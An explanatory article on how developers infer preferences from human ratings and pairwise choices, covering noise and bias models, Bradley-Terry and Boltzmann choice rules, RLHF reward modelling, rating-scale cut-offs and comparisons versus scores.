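# Inferring preferences from human ratings and choices: truthful answers, Gaussian noise and limited options

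## What a rating is assumed to measure

Preference inference means estimating what people value from their ratings and choices. Developers of chatbots, recommender systems and robots rely on it because they can seldom write down in advance a formula for a good reply, a good film or a safe path across a room. In the simplest case, a person reads a chatbot's answers and scores each one from 0 to 100. Suppose this rater gives one answer 74 and another 58. The rater may like the first answer better, but the same scores could also result if the rater misread the second answer, grew stricter between the two, or marked the second one down on purpose so that the chatbot would stop writing in that style.

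A developer needs a model of the rater to infer preferences from scores. This model is a set of assumptions about how preferences turn into answers. The usual model treats a rating as the rater's true value for an option plus random error, and a choice as a noisy pick of the best option available. The true value is how good the option is according to the rater's underlying preferences. No system can observe it, so every method has to rely on assumptions to infer it.

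### From feedback to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of such models. The RLHF Book, a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. A developer first trains a language model that can follow users' questions. The developer then collects human judgements of the model's outputs and uses them to fit a reward model, a function that predicts how highly people would value an output. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

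A reward model takes in a prompt and a reply and returns one number. Lecture slides from Stanford's *Reward Models* give the example of the prompt "I like to eat", where the reply "pie" earns a reward of 0.6 and "water" earns −2. During the last step, these numbers stand in for the raters, who never see most of the answers that the reward model scores. A wrong assumption about the raters therefore passes into the reward model and then into the chatbot's behaviour.

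### The rating equation

The standard model of a rating has three terms:

rating = true value + bias + noise

Averaging many answers reduces noise, which is error that varies from one answer to the next and averages to zero, but it doesn't reduce bias, which is error in the same direction each time.

The equation comes from tests of video quality, in which people watch short clips and score them, often on a five-level scale. Janowski and Pinson proposed a model of rating behaviour with a bias term and an error term in *Subject Bias* (2014), and extended it in *The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment* (2015). In several experiments, people scored the same clips more than once, and nobody exactly repeated their earlier scores. Janowski and Pinson attributed this to the rater's bias, the rater's inaccuracy, and the difficulty of scoring the particular clip. They found that the random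 part of a person's scoring spans about half of the rating scale.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, restated the equation for systems that learn from feedback. They credit it to Janowski and Pinson and assume the noise is Gaussian, or normally distributed. They give the bias a subscript for the situation and the action, so a rater may have a different bias for every answer. In the earlier equations, which Janowski, Nawała and colleagues (2019) set out side by side in *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis*, each rater has the same bias for every clip.

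Which version is true matters a good deal. Suppose a chatbot has produced three answers to one question, A, B and C. A rater's true values for them are 70, 60 and 40, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 15. About two thirds of this rater's scores for A fall between 55 and 85. The middle 90% span about 49 points, which is close to the half-scale that Janowski and Pinson reported, though the comparison is loose because their scale had five levels. With one rating of each answer, B scores higher than A about 32% of the time. With 25 independent ratings of each, B's average is higher than A's less than 1% of the time.

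A harsh rater who takes ten points off everything will produce averages near 60, 50 and 30, but the order of the answers and the gaps between them stay the same. A bias specific to one answer can change the order. If the rater skims long texts, always misses the best paragraph of A, and so scores A 15 points too low, the average for A settles at 55, below the 60 for B, and each further rating increases the system's confidence in the wrong order. Ji and colleagues make the general point that once bias reverses the order of the expected ratings, no amount of data can identify the best option.

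Ji and colleagues regard such flips as unrealistic because they think a rater's bias should not stop the rater from recognising the best option on average. Their model replaces the additive bias with a distortion that may stretch or compress the scale but must keep the order. In one example, the distortion squares the true value on a scale from 0 to 1, so answers A, B and C, with true values of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, receive average ratings of 0.49, 0.36 and 0.16. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between A and B grows from 0.10 to 0.13. Ji and colleagues assume that the distortion keeps the order because this makes the learning problem solvable; they do not derive the condition from measurements of raters.

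Even a constant bias distorts comparisons when different people score different answers. If a lenient rater, 15 points too generous, scores only B, and an unbiased one scores only A, B averages 75 and A averages 70, although B would have averaged 60 without the bias. To correct for this in video ratings, Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, estimate each rater's bias as the average gap between that rater's scores and the current estimates of quality. They subtract the bias, average the corrected scores for each clip, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. They weight each score by one over the square of the rater's standard deviation, so steadier raters count for more. A rater with a standard deviation of 30 has a quarter of the influence of one with 15.

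The remedy has a limit that no statistical method can remove. If every quality is raised by ten points and every bias is lowered by ten, the model fits the scores exactly as well as before. Li and colleagues therefore require the biases to average zero, reasoning that bias is relative and that a pool in which everyone is generous looks the same as one in which nobody is. This constraint is harmless for ranking clips, but a fault shared by all the raters cannot be detected from their scores.

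Ratings are also assumed to measure different things in the two fields. The "true quality" of a clip is a property of the clip, the same for all viewers. Li and Bampis, in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016), describe their target as the scores of a hypothetical unbiased and consistent viewer. Their framework can only represent a viewer with unusual tastes as biased or erratic. A system meant to learn what one particular person likes has to learn those tastes, so a procedure that subtracts them as bias discards the information the system needs.

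### Truthful, accurate and consistent answers

Most systems that learn from people assume that bias is zero instead of estimating it. Their developers suppose that raters answer truthfully, take this to mean that the ratings are unbiased, and assume that the noise is Gaussian. Each rating is then the true value plus symmetrical noise, so averaging enough ratings recovers the true value. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, found that most approaches to learning from human feedback treat people as noisy but unbiased. They added that this model "is, of course, wrong", but is attractive because it keeps the learning problem tractable.

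Truthful answers can still be biased. A truthful answer reports the rater's own valuation, without altering it to change what the system does. An accurate answer is close to the true value. A consistent answer is one the rater would give again. A rater can have any of these qualities without the others, as four imaginary raters show. Each would value A at 70 on full consideration, and each scores it three times.

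| Rater | Scores for A | Truthful | Accurate on average | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an honest but fluctuating impression | 58, 85, 67 | yes | yes | no |
| Honestly misreads the answer every time | 50, 51, 49 | yes | no | yes |
| Exaggerates to promote answers like A | 100, 100, 100 | no | no | yes |
| Copies a colleague's score without reading | 70, 70, 70 | no | yes | yes |

Asking for the same ratings again reveals the noise in the first rater's scores, but it doesn't distinguish the other three raters, who each give almost the same scores every time. To tell the honest misreader from the exaggerator, a system needs information from outside the scores, such as what the rater stands to gain.

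Common measures of data quality have the same limitation. Stanford's *Glossary* of preference-learning terms defines reliability as one minus the ratio of error variance to total variance, so it runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. For answers A, B and C, the true values have a variance of about 156 and the noise has a variance of 225, which gives single ratings a reliability of 0.41. A rater who always gives A 100 and the other two 0 would have an estimated reliability of 1, because the repeated scores would be identical. High agreement between a rater's first and second scores is therefore evidence only of consistency.

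### From ratings to choices

Many systems show the rater two answers and ask which is better, rather than asking for a number. Each answer is still assumed to have a true value, with some randomness added, but the system records only the rater's choice. Three rules for turning values into choice probabilities recur throughout the literature.

In the Thurstone model, which dates from 1927, each option's felt value is its true value plus Gaussian noise, and the rater picks the option with the higher felt value. Writing v for true value, σ for the standard deviation of the noise and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is

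P(A over B) = Φ( (v(A) − v(B)) / (√2 · σ) )

The √2 appears because the variance of the difference between the two independent noises is twice the variance of either. With the values above, the rater picks A over B 68% of the time, B over C 83% and A over C 92%.

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, makes the log-odds of a choice equal to the difference between two scores, s(A) and s(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

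The Boltzmann choice rule covers any number of options. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant, beta:

P(A) = exp(beta · v(A)) / (sum of exp(beta · v) over all the options)

Beta is the rationality parameter. When beta is zero, the rater picks at random, and as beta grows, the rater picks the best option more reliably.

With two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, with each score equal to beta times the true value. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) places both, along with the Thurstone model, in the family of random utility models, in which a person's choice follows a noisy utility. The three differ only in how the noise is distributed. Gaussian noise gives the Thurstone model, and Gumbel noise, which has a longer tail on the high side, gives Bradley-Terry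 and Boltzmann. For pairs, the practical difference is small. With beta set to 0.076 so that Bradley-Terry and Thurstone agree on A against B, Bradley-Terry gives 82% for B over C and 91% for A over C, each about one point below the Thurstone figure. When all three answers are offered, the Boltzmann rule at the same beta gives A 63.7%, B 29.8% and C 6.5%.

Language-model developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes it as the backbone of reward modelling, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists preference alignment in machine learning among its current applications. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. For instance, if "pie" scores 0.6 and "water" scores −2, the formula gives a 93% probability that a rater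 chooses "pie".

The exponential form has a justification for choices among three or more options, but for pairs it is partly a convention. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it from a condition on how the odds between two options change when others are added. That condition does not apply when there are only two options, so any increasing function of the difference in value would do. Pitis also notes that choices reveal only the product of beta and the scale of the values. Values of 70, 60 and 40 with a beta of 0.076 predict the same choices as values of 7, 6 and 4 with a beta of 0.76. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a rater with strong preferences and unsteady judgement from one with mild preferences and steady judgement.

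### Every kind of feedback as a choice

People convey what they want in many other ways, such as giving instructions, pressing a thumbs-down button, or pushing a robot's arm aside. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed interpreting all of these as choices under the Boltzmann rule. Their method requires a choice set, which contains the options the person was choosing from, and a grounding function, which translates each option into something the system can evaluate, such as a path that a robot might take.

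A comparison is easy to interpret because the person chooses directly between two options that the system displays. Switching off a robot is harder to interpret. Jeon and colleagues assume that the person chose between pressing the off button and doing nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot following its path up to that point and then standing still, while doing nothing corresponds to the full path the robot was about to complete. The press is therefore a comparison between two paths, and the robot can learn from it that the rest of its plan was worse than stopping. Instructions work in the same way. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. A system that considers what else the person could have said can infer that they did not want it to stay still.

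The choice of grounding can change what a system concludes from an approval button. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore let a reward stand for what the robot did and a punishment stand for what the person had expected it to do. Answer B has a true value of 60. Under this grounding, with a beta of 0.076, a user who expected an answer worth 45 presses thumbs-up 76% of the time, and a user who expected one worth 65 does so 41% of the time. A system that treats the button as a plain measure of quality will record this difference in expectations as a difference in quality.

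Once feedback is expressed as a choice, the system can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose it initially assigns a 50% probability to A being worth 70 and B 60, and 50% to the reverse. If the rater picks A, the probability of the first possibility rises to 68%, and a second, independent pick of A raises it to 82%.

Jeon and colleagues also justify the Boltzmann rule by considering a person who settles for a good enough option, one that falls short of the best by some fixed amount on average. They show that the Boltzmann rule is the distribution that adds the least information to that description. In the three-answer example, the average value of the chosen answer is about 65, 5 points short of the best, while a rater choosing at random would fall 13 points short. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats this choice model as a general account of human feedback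 and notes its wide use and the objections to it.

A score from 0 to 100 can be modelled in the same way, although Jeon and colleagues do not list it among their kinds of feedback. The rater chooses one of 101 numbers. If the value of typing a number is minus its squared distance from the true value, and beta is 1/450, the Boltzmann rule yields ratings with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 15, apart from rounding and the cut-off at either end of the scale. Assuming that the rater is truthful then means assuming a motive, which is that the rater gains only by typing a number near the true value. A rater who cares what the chatbot will do next has a different goal, and the best number to type may be 0 or 100.

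To draw a conclusion about answers A, B and C from such feedback, a system relies on four assumptions. The first is that the noise is Gaussian, which makes a score of 100 for C a very rare accident rather than an ordinary lapse of attention. The second is that the rater answers truthfully, so a low score for B expresses a low opinion of B. The third is that the system has correct information about the choice set, including whether A was on the screen when the rater picked B and whether the rater noticed it. The fourth is that the system has the correct rule for how the rater picks, including the value of beta. This rule determines how much a single choice of B over A should count against the belief that A is better.

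## Gaussian noise in ratings

If a rater's errors follow a normal distribution around the true value, the best estimate of that value is the plain average of the ratings. Suppose the true value is v and the noise has standard deviation σ. The probability of a particular rating x is then proportional to exp(−(x − v)² / 2σ²). For several independent ratings these probabilities multiply, so the exponents add:

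probability of all the ratings ∝ exp( −Σ(xᵢ − v)² / 2σ² )

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the v that makes this probability largest. This v minimizes the sum of squared distances to the ratings, so it is their average.

Reward models that learn from scores often rely on the same argument. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) fit a reward model to ratings from 1 to 10 by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. This is equivalent to maximum likelihood under Gaussian noise of constant spread, whether or not a developer intends to assume such noise. Their ratings come from simulations of robots and vehicles. They divide the range of total rewards into ten bins of equal width, rate each stretch of behaviour by its bin, and study the effect of mistakes by adding Gaussian noise, truncated to fit the scale. The simulated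 rater therefore has equal steps and roughly Gaussian errors by construction, so a method's success with this rater is not evidence that human raters have either.

### Averaging and its limits

The error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of ratings. With a standard deviation of 15, one rating is typically off by 15 points, the average of nine by 5, and the average of a hundred by 1.5. Answers A and B have true values of 70 and 60. The probability that A's average comes out above B's is

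P(A first) = Φ( gap · √n / (√2 · σ) )

where the gap is the difference between the expected ratings, here 10 points. Now suppose that the rater overrates B by 15 points every time, perhaps because B has a confident tone. B's expected rating is then 75, and the gap becomes −5.

| Ratings of each answer | A first, no bias | A first, B overrated by 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
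| 25 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | under 0.01 |

After a hundred ratings of each answer, a system that assumes the ratings are unbiased and starts with no information about either answer would typically assign about 99% probability to B being better. The typical error in its estimate for B is √(15² + 15²/n), where n is the number of ratings of B. This error falls from 21 points with one rating to 16 with nine, but more ratings barely reduce it further because it can't drop below 15.

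A bias too small to reverse the order still increases the number of ratings needed. If the rater overrates B by only 5 points, A's expected rating is still higher, but by 5 points instead of 10. Halving the gap quadruples the number of ratings needed, so reaching a probability of 0.92 takes 36 ratings of each answer instead of nine.

The usual assumption of Gaussian noise is that errors average zero, have the same spread for every rater and option, and are independent of one another, and that large errors are extremely rare. Using the raw scores also assumes that the scale has no ends and that a ten-point difference means the same amount everywhere on it. But the average of many ratings approaches the true value whatever the shape of the noise, as long as the errors are independent, have finite spread and average zero. The Gaussian shape matters mostly when there are few ratings, or when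 a system has to decide how much weight to give an unusual one.

Independence matters much more. Errors in different ratings of the same answer may share a cause, as when several raters skim the same dense paragraph or one rater remembers an earlier score and repeats it. If any two errors for an answer have a correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n ratings is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below σ²ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging nine ratings of each answer puts A above B 81% of the time instead of 92%, and no number of ratings can raise this above 85%. In effect the shared error is a bias that the system treats as noise. An error that A and B have in common, such as one caused by a rater's bad mood throughout the session, does less harm because it cancels in the comparison.

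The thin tails of Gaussian noise are its least plausible feature. Answer C has a true value of 40, so under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15, it should receive a score of 100 about once in 30,000 ratings. A rater who drags the slider to the wrong end once in 200 ratings is not unusually careless, but would produce such scores far more often than the model predicts. If one of nine ratings is a slip to 100 and the other eight are 40, the average rises to 47 while the median stays at 40. The median is the maximum-likelihood estimate under Laplace noise, whose log-probability falls in proportion to distance rather than squared distance, so a developer who expects occasional slips has a principled reason to use it. Rare large errors become more dangerous when a system searches for high-scoring answers instead of averaging scores.

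### Rating the same thing again

In experiments where people rated the same films more than once, the root-mean-square difference between a person's ratings of the same film was about 0.56 to 0.82. The order of the films and the time between ratings both affected the amount of noise. A model that gives every rating the same spread does not account for this variation.

Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, ran a more intensive version with 67 people from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. The participants watched ten trailers for films and television shows and rated them on a five-star scale in five rounds. Five of the trailers were distractors, included to make it harder for people to remember their earlier scores, because remembering them would have made people look more consistent than they were. The other five trailers received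 1,675 ratings in total. Only 35% of users gave constant ratings, about half used two different scores and 15% used three or more.

The spread varied widely. Jasberg and Sizov computed a variance for each pair of user and trailer, and found that the variances follow an exponential distribution with a rate of 2.11. Under that distribution, half the pairs have a standard deviation below 0.57 stars, and a tenth have one above 1.04. Some of this variation is noise, because five ratings give only a rough estimate of a variance. Even so, treating all raters as equally reliable gives the erratic ones too much influence, though it doesn't bias the average as long as their errors centre on the true value.

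The same data provide little evidence about whether the noise is Gaussian. For every set of five ratings that varied at all, Jasberg and Sizov ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the theoretical one. The test never rejected the Gaussian model, but with five observations it rejects only if the gap exceeds about 0.56. Four ratings of one star and one of five stars, which is about as lopsided as a set can be, produce a gap of 0.49 and pass, so the result is also compatible with almost any other distribution.

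#### The magic barrier

Developers of recommender systems usually judge a system by its root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. If people's ratings fluctuate, even a perfect system has an RMSE above zero. Researchers call this floor the magic barrier, which *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* describes as the lowest error to expect from any recommendation algorithm. The best possible prediction of a user's rating for a film is the average rating the user would give over many repetitions. The remaining error is noise, so the barrier equals the square root of the average noise variance. For the rater of answers A, B and C, a system that predicted all three true values exactly would still have an RMSE of 15.

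Jasberg and Sizov put the barrier in their experiment at about 0.733 stars. This figure applies only to the 213 of 335 user-trailer pairs whose ratings varied. Including the other 122 pairs, with zero variance, would lower it to about 0.58. They also showed that the barrier fluctuates. When they scored three recommenders on each round of ratings, they got three different rankings, and the recommender with the best possible predictions did not always rank first.

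They then applied the result to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Netflix had not collected repeated ratings, so they gave each of the 2.8 million test ratings a variance drawn from the distribution in their own experiment. The estimated barrier was 0.6687, against the winner's RMSE of 0.8567, suggesting that the winning system's error could still fall by about a fifth. This estimate assumes that Netflix subscribers would be about as inconsistent in rating whole films as the experiment's 67 participants were in rating trailers, which nobody had checked.

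The barrier limits only measured accuracy. A system can pool many ratings to estimate a true value to within less than the barrier, but a test against single ratings cannot show the improvement. A recommender can also reach the barrier while reproducing every consistent mistake its users make, because the ideal system in the definition predicts a person's average rating. If the rater always overrates B by 15 points, the ideal prediction for B is 75.

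If noise limits the test, one response is to remove some of it by asking users again. In *Rate it again* (2009), Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues asked users to re-rate items and used the new answers to clean up the dataset before training. They reported very significant gains in accuracy. Since re-rating a whole dataset is impractical, they also studied the gains from re-rating only part of it.

Jasberg and Sizov (2018), in *Dealing with Uncertainties in User Feedback*, disputed the benefit. They compared an RMSE of 0.8647 after cleaning with 0.8800 for the same algorithm without it, and argued that both could be draws from one distribution, because a single 95% interval of rating noise covers them. But their earlier paper gave the standard deviation of the barrier on the Netflix test set as 0.0007, which makes the interval about 0.003 wide, much too narrow to cover two scores 0.015 apart.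 Elsewhere in that paper they took the square root of 0.0007, as if it were a variance, which makes the interval nearly forty times wider. Their own formula, applied to 2.8 million ratings, gives a standard deviation of about 0.0004. By that formula, their objection holds for a test set of fewer than roughly 30,000 ratings and fails for the full Netflix set. Their broader point is still sound for small experiments, where rating noise can change which of two good systems scores better.

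### The ends of the scale

Normally distributed noise can push a rater's felt value past the end of the rating scale. If an answer's true value is 95 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the felt value has a standard deviation of 15, the felt value exceeds 100 about 37% of the time. The rater can then only enter 100. This limits the high errors but not the low ones, so the ratings average about 91. Similarly, an answer worth 5 gets an average rating of about 9, because felt values below 0 are entered as 0.

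The cut-off compresses differences between good answers. An answer worth 85 gets an average rating of just under 84, so the ten-point gap between it and the answer worth 95 shrinks to about seven and a half. The cut-off also reduces the spread of ratings, from 15 points to about 10 for the answer worth 95. This hides some of the disagreement about good answers, so a developer who sees their steadier ratings might wrongly conclude that people judge them more reliably.

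If the underlying noise is the same for every answer, average ratings still rank the answers correctly, because a higher true value produces a higher average. The ranking can be wrong when the noise differs. Suppose a long technical answer is worth 95 but is hard to judge, so raters' felt values have a standard deviation of 25. A short answer is worth 92 and is easy to judge, with a standard deviation of 5. The technical answer averages about 87 and the short one about 92, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct the order. Unequal noise wouldn't bias the averages on an unlimited scale, but with the cut-off it lowers the averages of answers that are good but difficult to assess.

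The median avoids this problem. Fewer than half of the felt values for the technical answer exceed 100, so cutting them off at 100 leaves the middle score at 95. A developer could also model the cut-off by treating a score of 100 as "100 or more". This recovers the true value if the noise is Gaussian, so it depends more on the shape of the noise than plain averaging does.

### Whether equal steps mean equal differences

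Averaging ratings also assumes that the steps of the scale are equal, so that the difference between one and two stars represents as much value as the difference between four and five. If the stars only give an order, other numbers in the same order would work equally well, and the choice of numbers can change which option has the highest average. Suppose one reply receives three stars from each of four raters, and another receives one, one, four and five. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.75. But if five stars means exceptional and is counted as 8, the second has the higher average, 3.5 against 3.

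Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, raised this objection to research on happiness, where surveys typically ask people whether they are very, pretty or not too happy. Each category covers a range of happiness, and the answer doesn't show where in that range a person falls. Bond and Lang argue that ranking two groups' average happiness without further assumptions requires conditions so strong that real data are unlikely ever to meet them.

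Researchers usually also assume that happiness in each group follows a normal distribution, and they estimate its mean and spread from the share of people in each category. Bond and Lang show that relabelling the scale can reverse the resulting ranking unless the two groups have exactly equal variances. For example, suppose one group has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The first group is happier on average. Replacing every value x with exp(x) keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The average of exp(x) for a normal distribution is exp(mean + variance/2), so the groups now average 4.48 and 4.57, and the second is happier on average. If the happier group has the larger variance, a transformation that stretches the bottom of the scale can reverse the ranking.

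In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang applied such transformations to nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in each. The areas include the relation between happiness and age, the effects of marriage and children, and comparisons between countries. Their tests also consistently rejected the idea that different groups translate their feelings into categories in the same way. This matters for any system that pools ratings, because one person may give four stars where another who feels the same gives three.

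In reply, Kaiser and Vendrik argue in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?* (2021) that people use response scales in an approximately linear way, drawing on economic and psychological research. A transformation that reverses a finding may be mathematically possible but require people to use the scale in a way that nobody does. Kaiser and Vendrik also trace the reversals to variables whose effects differ across levels of happiness, and provide a test for whether relabelling can reverse a given result. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined.

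The dispute is about how much a researcher may assume about how people use a scale. Bond and Lang ask what the answers establish by themselves, while Kaiser and Vendrik also consider outside evidence about reporting. The second standard seems more useful to a developer, who has to act on some estimate, but it requires that outside evidence. Kaiser and Vendrik say their theoretical points apply to any subjective report on an ordered scale, but their survey evidence concerns happiness. Whether people score chatbot answers linearly is a separate empirical question.

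The objection also has less force for a single rater than for a population. If one rater's scores for A and B are 70 and 60 plus noise of the same spread, A is more likely than B to exceed any threshold on the scale, so A keeps the higher average under every relabelling that preserves the order of the scores. Relabelling can still change the size of the gap, which matters if the system has to trade quality against something else. The ranking itself can change when the spreads differ, and they differ most when a system averages over people with different tastes. A reply that half the users love and half dislike can rank above or below a reply that everyone finds acceptable, depending on the labels.

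Some methods don't need equal steps. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2022) ranks happiness by medians. Relabelling a scale cannot change which person is in the middle, so it cannot change a ranking by medians. However, a median ignores how strongly the people on either side feel, and many options will tie on a five-star scale.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) train a reward model on labels that people give to a simulated robot's behaviour, such as bad, neutral or good. Their method, R4, uses only the order of the labels, not how much better "good" is than "neutral". It draws one example from each class, ranks the examples by predicted reward, and penalises the mean squared difference between these ranks and the human labels. If three examples have the labels 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model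 ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty. Kharyal and colleagues also let raters add or merge classes during training, because people recalibrate their standards as a robot improves.

They prove that, under their assumptions, the method finds all the reward functions that fit the ratings and no others. The proof does not assume equal steps between ratings, but it does assume that the ratings contain no noise, so that everything labelled "good" truly is better than everything labelled "neutral". This is a stricter assumption than Gaussian noise. In practice the method seems to tolerate some error. In a study with human participants on two robot tasks, it outperformed an earlier rating-based method, although the participants varied a great deal.

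### A more general model of ratings

Ji and colleagues relax several parts of the Gaussian assumption together. They write

rating = h(true value, ε)

where ε is Gaussian but the function h may combine it with the true value in a complicated way. The noise in the final rating can therefore have an unequal spread and heavy tails. A developer doesn't know h, but Ji and colleagues impose three conditions on it. The average rating must rise strictly with the true value, which is their order-preserving requirement. The error around that average must be symmetrical, and no wilder than some polynomial in ε. Finally, the distortion must not stretch the scale too drastically, a technical condition that makes the proofs work.

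In their worked case, true values r run from 0 to 1 and

h(r, ε) = r² + r² · ε|ε|

The first term is the squaring distortion from the earlier example, and the second is the noise. Multiplying ε by its own size keeps its sign and makes large errors larger relative to small ones, and multiplying by r² makes the noise grow with the true value. The noise has a standard deviation of √3 · σ² · r². If σ, the standard deviation of ε, is 0.5, the ratings of A, B and C have standard deviations of 0.21, 0.16 and 0.07, so A's ratings vary three times as much as C's. Errors of more than three standard deviations occur 2.3% of the time, compared with 0.27% for Gaussian noise.

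Ji and colleagues interpret the formula as describing raters with strong tastes, who mark poor options too low and good ones too high, and are less certain about good ones. The formula fits only part of this description. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 always lowers it, so the average rating of a good option is also too low. The formula does describe a rater who makes fine distinctions among good options and few among bad ones. For example, true values of 0.1 and 0.2 have average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, while 0.8 and 0.9 have average ratings of 0.64 and 0.81.

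That flat lower end slows learning. The error in an average rating still shrinks as 1/√n, but the system has to undo the squaring to recover the true values, and near zero this means taking the square root of the error. Ji and colleagues prove that in the worst case the expected loss from choosing the wrong option shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4), even when the data cover every option equally. Halving the loss then takes sixteen times as many ratings, instead of the four times as many it would take at a rate of 1/√n.

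The heavy tails cause a separate failure when some options have few ratings. A standard precaution is to pick the option with the highest lower confidence bound, which is its average rating minus a penalty that is larger for options with fewer ratings. This stops an option from winning on one lucky score, and with Gaussian noise it leads to the best option as data accumulate. Ji and colleagues construct a case in which the ratings rank the options correctly on average, but the expected loss never falls below a fixed amount, however large the dataset. The developer knows the variance of the noise but not its shape, so the penalty is too small for the tails. Suppose the penalty is three standard deviations and a thousand poor replies have one rating each. Gaussian noise raises about one of them by more than the penalty, and noise of the form ε|ε| raises about eleven.

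A developer who knows the full distribution of the noise can enlarge the penalty and eventually recover the best option, but in the worked case the guaranteed rate is still only 1/n^(1/4). Ji and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic for human feedback. Jasberg and Sizov's data illustrate why, since with five ratings per trailer a developer can estimate the variance roughly but learn hardly anything about the tails. Ji and colleagues use these results in their comparison of ratings with pairwise choices.

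Their model still uses an unbounded scale. Ratings in the worked case can rise above 1 or fall below 0, and the symmetry condition excludes the lopsided errors that a cut-off produces. In the worked case, ratings become more erratic as options improve, whereas on a bounded scale with constant underlying noise, they become steadier near the top, as with the answer worth 95. To help decide between the two accounts, researchers could compare the variance of repeated ratings across options with different average scores, using a scale long enough that few ratings land on its ends.

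## Asking for comparisons instead of ratings

Many developers avoid rating scales by showing people two answers and asking which is better. The usual argument is that people use scales differently, so one rater's 70 may mean the same as another's 55. On this view, a rater's personal offset affects both answers in a comparison and cancels, which makes comparisons cleaner data than ratings.

Both premises are reasonable, but the offset cancels because the same person judges both answers. Subtracting that person's rating of B from their rating of A also removes it, so the offset causes errors only when different people rate different answers.

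Comparisons do remove some distortions that subtraction does not. A rater who scores everything between 60 and 80 shrinks the gap between A and B but still prefers A. A rater who would give two excellent answers 100 each can still pick the better one. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) lists this saturation among the main arguments for comparisons. It also lists the main argument against them, which is that comparing takes more effort, so people give fewer answers.

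### Biases that survive a comparison

If b(A) and b(B) are the rater's biases for the two answers, the Thurstone model gives

P(A over B) = Φ( (v(A) − v(B) + b(A) − b(B)) / (√2 · σ) )

A constant offset makes b(A) and b(B) equal, so it cancels out. A liking for long or confident answers cancels out only if A and B are equally long or confident. If B's confident tone again gives it 15 extra points, A wins a majority of 100 comparisons only about 2% of the time, so comparisons don't protect against this bias.

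Comparing answers side by side could even make such a bias larger. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this with language models as judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025). They recorded which of two replies each judge preferred, rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the replies directly, and in about 9% when it scored each reply separately on a scale from 1 to 7.

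Part of this difference may come from the coarseness of the scores. When two replies followed their formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. Scores that tie this often could also hide small real differences. But coarseness doesn't explain the whole result. When Tripathi and colleagues made one reply break an instruction and sound assertive, separate scores still identified the better reply about as reliably as before, while the accuracy of direct comparisons fell sharply. The experiments show that direct comparison can amplify a bias, but they involved no human raters, so they don't show that this happens in people.

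### What comparisons leave out

Adding the same constant to every true value leaves every comparison unchanged. A rater who prefers A to B may think both are excellent or both are useless, and can't say which if the question has no "neither" option. A system therefore can't learn from comparisons alone whether an answer is good enough to show.

Comparisons also cannot separate the strength of a preference from noise, just as they cannot separate beta from the scale of the values in the Boltzmann rule. In the Thurstone model, a gap of 10 points with a standard deviation of 15 and a gap of 20 with a standard deviation of 30 both lead the rater to pick A 68% of the time, because the probability depends only on the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that this ambiguity persists when every reply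 has its own mean and noise, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

When raters disagree, the share who prefer one reply doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. Suppose six in ten raters prefer reply A to reply B. A Bradley-Terry model trained on that share scores A about 0.41 above B, which is the natural log of 6/4. The gap would be the same whether raters found the replies almost equally good or had strong but opposite preferences.

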